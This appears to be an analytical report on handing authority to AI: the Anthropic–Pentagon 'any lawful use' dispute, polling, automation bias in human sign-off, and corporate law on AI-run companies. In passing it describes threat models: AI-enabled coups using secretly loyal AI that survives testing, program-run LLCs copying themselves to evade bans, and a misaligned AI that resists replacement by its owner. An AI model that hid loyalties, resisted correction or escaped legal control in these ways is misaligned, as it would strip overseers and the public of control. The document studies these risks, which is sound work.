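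Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused, and on 3 March he declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

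The US government and Anthropic both said they wanted people in charge. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military says humans made the final decisions in that war. It also quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department as saying that military authority belongs to the "Commander-in-Chief and Department of War, not a tech company". This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors. Anthropic answered that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance of this kind violates fundamental rights. One can accept Blanche's view of who should decide and still think Anthropic was right about the weapons.

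The courts have disagreed with each other, partly because Hegseth relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the two designations and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. She also blocked President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using the company's products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting evidence "slim."

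On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department may keep Claude out of its systems.

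The dispute has made it more expensive for a supplier to limit what armies delegate to AI. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and any rival that accepts the "any lawful use" terms can compete for the contracts. But retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on Anthropic's side, support that a supplier rarely gets in a dispute with a customer. If the full court rules for Anthropic, other suppliers will know that they can refuse such terms without being treated as a security risk, though they may still lose the sale.

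### Rulers who want obedient staff

A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the failure of martial law partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

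*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this protection. It describes three routes to a seizure of power by a small group or even one person:

1. A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him.
2. People who build AI give it a secret loyalty to themselves, which survives testing and takes effect once the military uses it.
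3. A few people get exclusive access to far better AI than anyone else's, and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

Openly replacing staff with AI is the closest to ordinary delegation. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so early refusal or obedience may spread. Either way, a ruler planning something illegal has a reason to prefer AI systems even if they are worse at the job.

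*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) extends the argument from soldiers to everyone else. Rich and powerful people have always needed workers, taxpayers and recruits. According to Carvalho, governments built welfare states partly to avert revolutions by people whose work they depended on. If AI and robots supply both the goods and the army, elites lose that reason to pay for schools or tolerate elections. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with terrible consequences, and offers it more as a scenario than a prediction.

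Oil-rich states give a rough idea of what happens when a government needs its people less. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic, partly because their governments need little tax from their citizens. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed countries over long periods and found no such general effect, so the evidence is mixed. The comparison is also limited because oil-rich rulers still need human soldiers.

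Generals will see that a ruler is replacing them with obedient machines, and may act against him while they still command troops. He would also come to depend on the engineers who build the machines, who could make them obey someone else. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers and check it for hidden loyalties, and that developers make and enforce rules against such misuse.

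A machine that refuses illegal orders would be a further protection, but it conflicts with what armies want from their equipment. A system that can refuse to take part in a coup can also refuse a lawful attack by mistake, which is close to the failure Hegseth described to the appeals court. The phrase "any lawful use" excludes coups, but it offers no protection against a commander who lies about what is lawful if the machine must accept the commander's word.

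### What the public wants

Voters could in principle stop governments from yielding to any of these pressures. Their views on AI in government depend heavily on whether the AI would give advice or make decisions.

In the best-known poll, from 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about having fewer national members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. NBC Washington reported that 51 per cent of Europeans and 75 per cent of people in China were in favour, while 60 per cent of Americans were opposed. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that majorities in Britain (69 per cent), the Netherlands (56 per cent) and Germany (54 per cent) also opposed the idea.

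IE University overstated its poll result when it announced that one in two Europeans wanted to replace their national MPs with robots. The question asked about both having fewer politicians and replacing them with AI, and the first idea is popular on its own. In 2020, about 70 per cent of Italian voters approved cutting their parliament by more than a third. Two years before the poll on MPs, the university had asked about AI making important decisions about running the country, and its *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports much lower support. Support may not have doubled between the two polls, because the questions were different.

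Global Dialogues has a similar problem. Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that 37 per cent of respondents thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. CIP's *Democracy and AI* reports 58 per cent for an almost identical question about local representatives. Either the small change in wording shifted the result by 21 points or one of the figures is wrong.

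The ninth round, which came after the sixth in August 2025, is more useful because it asked about many roles for AI. It had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, and CIP reports these answers.

| What the AI would do | Share of participants who accept or prefer it |
|---|---|
| Help people understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Apply existing rules quickly, instead of a longer meeting in person | 33.0% |
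| Represent a person's arguments | 26.6% |
| Find common ground that becomes the basis of new rules | 13.5% |
| Attend a meeting in a person's place | 9.5% |
| Decide on people's behalf | 3.7% |

The figures come from several questions that offered different options, so small gaps between them mean little. But the fall from about half to under 4 per cent is too large to explain that way, particularly as both answers were options in the same question. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than people, 70.6 per cent of participants said it should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8 per cent said it should never make the rules that everyone lives under. Many said humans should decide because humans have to live with the result.

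Only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to make community decisions for them, so much of the reluctance to let AI decide is a dislike of being represented at all. A low opinion of AI's ability doesn't explain it either, since 36.6 per cent in the same round agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives, about ten times as many as wanted it to. The sample is far from typical, however. CIP recruited participants online, and 67 per cent of them were under 35. Older people with less experience of chatbots might well be more hostile.

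Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. They were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself becoming a threat, which is consistent with concern about who configures a government's software.

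Public opinion like this makes it risky for a politician to appoint a machine as a judge or legislator. It puts much less pressure on her to limit a system that only advises, even though such a system may have much real authority. For example, if most people in a town ask the same assistant what a proposed tax would cost them, the people who train that assistant can influence the vote, even though each resident still makes up her own mind.

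## Does a person who signs off on a machine's decision still decide?

Governments and firms often respond to unease about machines deciding by requiring a person to sign off, which leaves formal authority with that person. One test of whether she also has real authority is what she would have done if the software had recommended something else. Suppose the officer in the bridge tender approves Ash's bid because the software ranks it first. If she would have approved Cedar's bid just as readily if the software had ranked it first, then the software chose the builder.

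Researchers can run this test by changing a machine's output and seeing whether people's decisions change with it. They have found that people often approve wrong answers but also reject many right ones.

### Who defers to a machine, and when

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict business students' performance from their application data. A statistical model did the same task. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their pay. Those who had first watched the model make predictions, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not.

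Across five studies, people who had seen both a model and a human make forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83 per cent of them had seen it do better. The human forecasters' errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in one task, and almost twice as large in a second, which involved ranking American states by number of airline passengers. People consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing it err, but mostly did not lose confidence in the human after seeing bigger errors. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion.

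In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite. Their participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm, but only 30 per cent when told it came from people. The man weighed 164 pounds, so following the advice more closely would have helped.

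In another of their experiments, 88 per cent of participants staked a bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66 per cent chose it over their own.

The two sets of results are consistent once we account for what participants had seen. Logg's participants knew nothing about the algorithm's record, and people in Dietvorst's studies who had not seen the model perform also preferred it or were indifferent. The kind of decision also matters. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not require treating someone as an individual. They accept it for detecting fraud but resist it for job interviews. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, though this varied with the domain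 and the label researchers used for the AI.

A reviewer's trust in a machine whose decisions she signs off on depends heavily on whether she sees its mistakes. A manager who approves software's rejection of a job applicant rarely learns how that person would have done, so she keeps trusting the software. But if she sees it make one embarrassing mistake, she may stop using it even if its decisions are better than hers.

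Expertise reduces deference, but that doesn't always improve judgment. Logg and her colleagues also tested 70 American national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An employer whose staff ignore its software could let them adjust each result by a few points. The staff would feel more in charge, but the software would determine far more of the outcomes than it did when they ignored it.

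### Why reviewers approve wrong answers

In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, led people to miss problems that the computer failed to point out. It also led them to follow wrong advice from the computer even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

Professionals make the same mistakes. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 45 per cent.

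Lack of time is one reason a person overseeing a machine may not decide. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late to prevent it. By then the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to stop supervising it.

A heavy caseload has the same effect as a short deadline. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna answered that the software was a simple sorting tool and that nobody went without care, because the patients had already been treated. But no doctor can read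 a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors cannot have judged each case before signing. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the Financial Times (2025) that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the machine if she lacks information. A bank employee who sees a credit score but not the borrower's records has nothing to compare the score with, so she is in the same position as the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model.

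She may also have a personal reason to approve, since, as Sotala argues, she can blame the software only if she followed it. Suppose a bad refusal costs her five times as much as a bad approval. If she thinks the software is wrong with probability *q*, refusing is better for her only when

*q* × 1 > (1 − *q*) × 5,

which means that *q* must be above 83 per cent. If both mistakes cost the employer the same, it would want her to refuse whenever *q* is above 50 per cent. She will therefore approve many decisions that she believes are probably wrong. In some professions the pressure runs the other way. Dietvorst and his colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting another person.

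### An experiment with hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight by having 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some used an AI that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. Both groups followed the recommendations in 55 per cent of cases, according to Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. An auditor could not have identified the discriminatory AI from the agreement rate alone.

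These professionals went against the advice in nearly half of all cases, so they were not simply approving everything. An earlier account of the project by EU Policy Lab (2024) describes them as largely ignoring it. But when they ignored it, they followed their own prejudices, such as a belief that some nationalities are more reliable than others. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

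The reviewers therefore had a good deal of authority but did not use it to prevent discrimination. No real jobs or loans were at stake in the experiment, and people might take more care when they are. Still, the result is a reason not to treat frequent refusals as proof that review works.

### When the reviewer makes the result worse

A reviewer can also lower the quality of decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in human sign-off.

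People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The gap was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a reviewer does when approving or refusing a decision. In tasks such as writing, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

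The most important factor was whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, adding AI improved on their performance alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments, which measured the share of correct answers, shows both effects with the same set-up and an equally accurate AI.

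| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews are also bad at spotting the AI's mistakes, so they overrule it in the wrong cases. They still have some real authority, because their choices change the results, but the results would be better if the AI decided alone.

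Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed. But the earlier analysis found the same pattern, and the two share almost no studies.

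Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which suggests that institutions could use people better than by having them approve finished decisions. The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of them tested models weaker than today's. Reviewers add the most in tasks where people judge better than AI, and there will be fewer of those tasks as models improve.

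### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Green concludes that governments should stop treating individual reviewers as their main safeguard. His article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds that people cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. The policies also make it easier for officials to introduce faulty or controversial software, because officials can promise that a human will check every decision. The reviewers then fail to correct the software's faults.

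The policies also let agencies and suppliers pass the blame to the reviewer. Similarly, after Herzberg's death, the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which was testing the car.

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human review it proposes works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

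A defender of sign-off can reply that if an agency kept its algorithm and dismissed the reviewers, the mistakes they now catch would go through. The bird experiment shows that reviewers improve results when they are better at the task than the machine. An agency can also help reviewers by explaining the algorithm to them. Walter (2023), writing for the German economic research institute ZEW, describes an experiment in which more people recognised that an algorithm was biased after receiving a simple explanation of it.

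This is a good reply to anyone who wants to remove reviewers, but a weaker defence of the policies Green criticises. Recognising a bias in an experiment is easier than correcting it under a full caseload. Walter also reports that American judges often overrule algorithms in ways that harm defendants. In one study, following the recommendations would have incarcerated considerably fewer people without reducing public safety.

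Green himself accepts human review where an agency has evidence that it works, so the remaining dispute is about who should have to supply that evidence. It seems fairer to ask the agency, because it can test its reviewers in a few weeks and a person it wrongly denies a benefit has no way to test them.

### Options that never reach the manager

Even an alert reviewer may be choosing from a list that the software has already narrowed. *Behavioural feasible set*, by Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements, tests how far AI models adjust their advice to a firm's circumstances. Park gave four models 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must either halt production or continue while monitoring the problem. Park posed each dilemma neutrally, then added pressure from shareholders,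 a financial crisis or competitors, and collected 50 answers to every version.

When the wording was neutral, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the more cautious or ethical option every time. Added pressure changed GPT's majority answer in 15 of 60 cases and Claude's in one.

Much of this rigidity comes from alignment training, in which a developer teaches a model to follow certain values. Park compared two versions of Meta's Llama that differ only in the training Meta added at the end. Pressure changed the answer in 20 of the 30 cases where the version without that training had at first favoured the cautious option, compared with 5 of 57 such cases for the version with it.

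The paper scores how hard an answer is to reverse as

−½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of neutral answers that favour the cautious option. The score is 0 when the model is evenly divided, 0.51 when *p* is 90 per cent and 1.61 when *p* is 99 per cent. In the trained Llama, pressure reversed two of the four dilemmas with the lowest scores and none of the nine with scores above 1. A firm can therefore estimate how flexible a model will be by asking it the same neutral question many times.

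The training also changed whose interests came first. Park asked both versions of Llama to rank five groups in decisions such as how to cut costs. The untrained version put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its answers and customers first in 8 per cent. The trained version put shareholders first in 28 per cent and customers first in 42 per cent. Neither version was neutral, and a manager who used one of them would not know whose interests she was putting first.

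A model that gives the same advice about contaminated food even when the company is short of money may be showing good judgement. The manager can also ignore the advice, and Park did not test whether managers follow it. The study's commercial models were small, and larger models may respond more to context. The risk is in decisions where the firm has good reasons of its own. If a manager approves a hundred recommendations that would have been the same whatever she had told the model about her firm, the model's supplier has made part of each decision. Park advises firms to test for this before they choose a supplier, to repeat the tests after every update, and not to let AI rank the options on subjects where its answers barely change with what the firm tells it.

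### Deference without deadlines

People also hand decisions to chatbots in private life, where they can take their time and nobody punishes them for refusing, so deadlines and employers cannot fully explain deference. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Its lead authors, who work at Anthropic, used Claude to look for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values.

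Only about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The other two kinds of severe case were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. There were signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that a user had acted inconsistently with their values in 0.018 per cent.

Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development. Some users asked what to say to a partner or relative, sent Claude's text word for word and regretted it. One typical reaction was "It wasn't me." These users had complete formal authority over the message, since only they could send it.

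Users seldom pushed back, and they rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. The same is probably true at work, so an institution will learn little about whether its staff check the AI's advice by asking whether they like it.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, and the mix of people who give ratings may have changed. They also saw only single conversations, so they missed anyone who regretted a decision later and did not tell Claude. Private messages are only indirect evidence about officials and managers, who have training and colleagues. But the study suggests that giving reviewers more time and the power to refuse will not be enough if they do not want to decide.

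### When sign-off is a real check

The easiest condition to verify is whether the reviewer has enough time. If it takes ten minutes to read a file, she can read about 45 in a working day. An agency that sends her 300 a day has in effect let the software decide most of them. The agency can check this in its computer logs, which record how long each file stayed open.

The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the machine. She should be able to see the original evidence and, at least sometimes, reach a view before she sees the software's answer, as Logg's participants did with the photograph. Reaching a view first in every case would use up most of the savings from automation. An agency could instead have her do it in a random one in twenty cases, and compare those decisions with the ones she makes after seeing the answer. A large difference would mean the software is influencing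 her decisions.

A person who signs off on a machine's decisions needs to be able to refuse in practice as well as formally. If reviewers must explain refusals in writing but not approvals, as was reportedly once the case for Chinese judges who rejected an AI's recommendation, approving becomes the easier choice. An employer can correct this by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals, and by not punishing refusals that were reasonable at the time.

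Finally, the institution needs records of how often reviewers refuse and whether those refusals were right, because the refusal rate alone does not show how well a reviewer is checking. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong, and two reviewers each see all 10,000 and refuse 100. The first stops 80 wrong decisions and 20 right ones. The second stops two wrong decisions and 98 right ones, which is what she would achieve on average by refusing at random, yet both have a refusal rate of 1 per cent.

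Institutions often do not know which decisions were wrong, but they can plant some errors themselves. Airports already do this with software that adds images of guns and knives to X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. A government could similarly give procurement officers a few rankings that put a plainly worse bid first, and count how many officers approve them.

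## What holds delegation back?

Testing human reviewers with planted errors costs money, so few institutions will do it unless something forces them to take human review seriously. Laws that limit who may hold an office keep formal authority with people but have little effect on real authority. Rules about how an institution may make a decision come closer to limiting real authority. Firms also hold back because mistakes are expensive, professions defend their work, and AI agents still do things nobody asked for.

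### Rules about who may hold an office

Company law often reserves the top positions for human beings. About two-thirds of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so that state's rule matters most. The Delaware Code requires every board member to be "a natural person". Nevada has the same rule for officers, such as a company's president. California's code is less clear, because its definition of a person "includes" corporations and human beings. According to the National Law Review, courts usually read "includes" as leaving a list open, which might allow an AI president.

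Britain is less strict than Delaware. Its *Companies Act 2006* requires only one director to be a natural person. According to the Act's explanatory notes, any legal person may fill the other seats, including another company. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be a director, but a company that sits on a board could let software decide how it votes. In 2015 Parliament approved a rule that would require every director to be human, with some exceptions, but as of August 2026 it was in force only "for specified purposes", so one human director was still enough.

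British law also gives many of a director's duties to a "shadow director," a person without a seat on a company's board whose instructions the directors usually follow. A program whose recommendations a board always followed would fit this description, except that it is not a person.

None of these rules stops directors from taking an AI's advice. Delaware's courts forbid directors to delegate duties "at the heart" of managing the company, as Business Law Today explains. A board would probably break this rule if it let a program decide whether to sell the company, but probably not if it discussed the program's recommendation for ten minutes and then voted for it.

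*AI In The C-Suite* (2026) examines another Delaware rule, which protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and certain other people. An AI program doesn't belong to any of these groups, but a finance chief who presents its figures is an officer. Directors are therefore legally safer if a human presents the AI's work to them, even if that human adds nothing to it.

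Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah. Tennessee followed in April 2026, excluding AI and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in its statutes, according to FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but it had not become law as of 21 April, the date of the last action listed in Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026).

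The sponsors of bills to deny AI legal personhood had different motives. Oklahoma's wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Washington State's bill, which also denies personhood to the weather, was mainly a reaction to voters who had given a river legal rights. The Regulatory Review objects that these laws settle the question permanently, with no expiry date or scientific review. That overstates the problem, since legislatures can repeal laws, but a law with no review date may well stay in force long after the technology has changed.

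The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and would void any such appointment. It would also bar AI from owning property and make a system's owner or user responsible for harm the system caused. The bill had three committee hearings but no recorded vote as of August 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* committee page.

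If the bill passed, a shop owner in Ohio could not appoint software as manager, the way Andon Labs appointed Luna in San Francisco. The owner could still let the same software set prices, order stock and recommend whom to dismiss. The bill's section on harm would probably restrain the owner more than its ban on titles, because the owner would have to pay for the software's mistakes.

### Companies with no human members

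An AI may not need to be a legal person if it can control one. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already allows this through the limited liability company (LLC). The owners of an LLC, called members, write most of its internal rules themselves in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

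1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has it adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program determines.
3. She transfers the program and its equipment to the company.
4. She leaves, so the company has no members.

The company still has the formal authority to sign contracts, own property and sue, but the program has the real authority, and nobody inside the company can overrule the program.

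The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects to the last step, arguing that courts would not let an LLC continue without members, partly because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition does not override the rest of a statute, and that New York's law describes situations in which an LLC survives the loss of its last member. Those situations show that an LLC can go without members temporarily, but they are weaker support for the claim that it can do so permanently.

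Bayern also offers ways to avoid the problem. The founder could create two LLCs and make each the only member of the other. Or she could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to vote against everything. At most 980 could then vote in favour, so the LLC would have members, but they could never overrule the program.

Directors of ordinary corporations must be human, which Bayern thought would keep AI from controlling those corporations. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, found a way around this rule too. Delaware requires a board of directors unless the company's founding document provides otherwise, so he registered a corporation whose founding document gave it no board and put an LLC in charge, and Delaware accepted it. A registration is weaker evidence than a court ruling, but it shows that the rule may be easy to avoid.

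LoPucki meant to warn people. Bayern sees little danger, because a program can already do the same things with the help of one willing human. LoPucki answers that a program may lack the pity or fear of prison that a human helper might feel. A program can also copy itself. If ten countries are each 90 per cent likely to ban companies controlled by programs, and a program has a company in each, one company will survive on average. If the countries decide independently, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

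A program would still need a bank account, and American banks must generally identify a human who controls a company before opening an account for it. But LoPucki's worry that governments do not know who controls the companies they register has become more serious. Congress ordered most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury in 2021, but the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States in March 2025.

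Some governments now want to openly permit companies run by AI. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal to give an AI agent its own legal entity, which could sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits, within a regulator-supervised trial. Delaware was still considering the law in November, and *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports an unresolved question about transparency. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill for AI-operated businesses in May, according to *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (PYMNTS, 2026).

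Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports that two researchers have repeated the warning about copies. A supervised trial is safer than Bayern's method in one respect, because the regulator knows which companies an AI runs. But American courts generally judge a company's internal management by the law of the state that registered it. If Delaware lets AI run companies, a ban like Ohio's may have little effect on Delaware companies doing business in Ohio.

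### Should AI have legal rights of its own?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving AI some legal rights would protect people. They are concerned with future systems at least as capable as humans that pursue goals people did not intend. The owner of such a system would want to replace it, because a system whose goals overlap with hers by 80 per cent is worth much more to her than one with a 40 per cent overlap. The AI would expect this and try to prevent it. The two would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, like the two tenant-screening firms that dropped human review, because each would do best by disabling the other first.

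They think a right not to be switched off would not solve the problem, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more powerful. They propose instead letting AI make contracts, own property and sue those who harm it. Trade would then benefit both sides, giving each a reason to keep the other around. Suppose each could gain 30 once by destroying the other, or 5 a year by trading. Trade is the better choice if it lasts more than six years. Under present law, the AI could neither enforce a bargain nor keep what it earned, so it would not have this reason for peace.

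The argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious, because companies already have these rights and nobody thinks they have feelings. But a company's directors and owners are people who can go to prison or lose their savings, and LoPucki objects that an AI on its own has no equivalent fear.

Trade also protects people only while they have something the AI wants to buy. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, as Herbert Simon did when he expected firms to leave grievances to people. They may be right that human work would keep some value, but it could be worth less to the AI than the land and electricity people use. An AI that could own property could also buy shares and elect directors, which would give it more power over institutions than any adviser has.

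Personhood might also help people avoid responsibility, as Pope Leo warned. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, raised the question of whether to grant AI legal personality in *AI and the Law* (2025). According to Burges Salmon's *Should AI be given legal personality*, the commission noted that an AI that had to pay for its own mistakes might have a reason to avoid them, but that its developers could escape liability they ought to bear. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the commission thought it "not clear presently" that any system was advanced enough for personhood.

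That seems right for the systems of 2026, though Salib and Goldstein's argument was not mainly about those systems. But Delaware's proposed entity would have nearly the same rights they recommend, so states could give AI these rights to attract business without deciding whether doing so makes people safer.

### Rules about how decisions are made

The best-known limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant give her view, contest the decision and have a human review it. Article 22 therefore permits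 level 4 in these cases.

Firms could try to get around the words "based solely on" by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had given it unfavourable information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had arrived at her score, it described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions.

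In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when choosing whether to lend. Otherwise neither party would have to explain a refusal properly, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not officially have made a decision.

The SCHUFA ruling makes real authority matter in law, whereas Albania's Constitutional Court considered only whether Diella had formal powers. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below 600, the credit agency has in effect decided most of those cases, even if the bank formally issues the refusals. But the court in SCHUFA did not say how heavily a bank must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers consider the score important but not usually decisive by itself. A bank that wants to stay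 outside Article 22 has a reason to say the same, and an applicant would need the bank's refusal records to prove otherwise.

Article 22 also protects only human beings, so it would not help Ash, Birch and Cedar, the firms bidding for the town's bridge, if software chose the winner.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in most cases that don't use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about such a decision and let them contest it before a human. A British lender can therefore work at level 4 without needing one of the three exceptions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change, which would let firms rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

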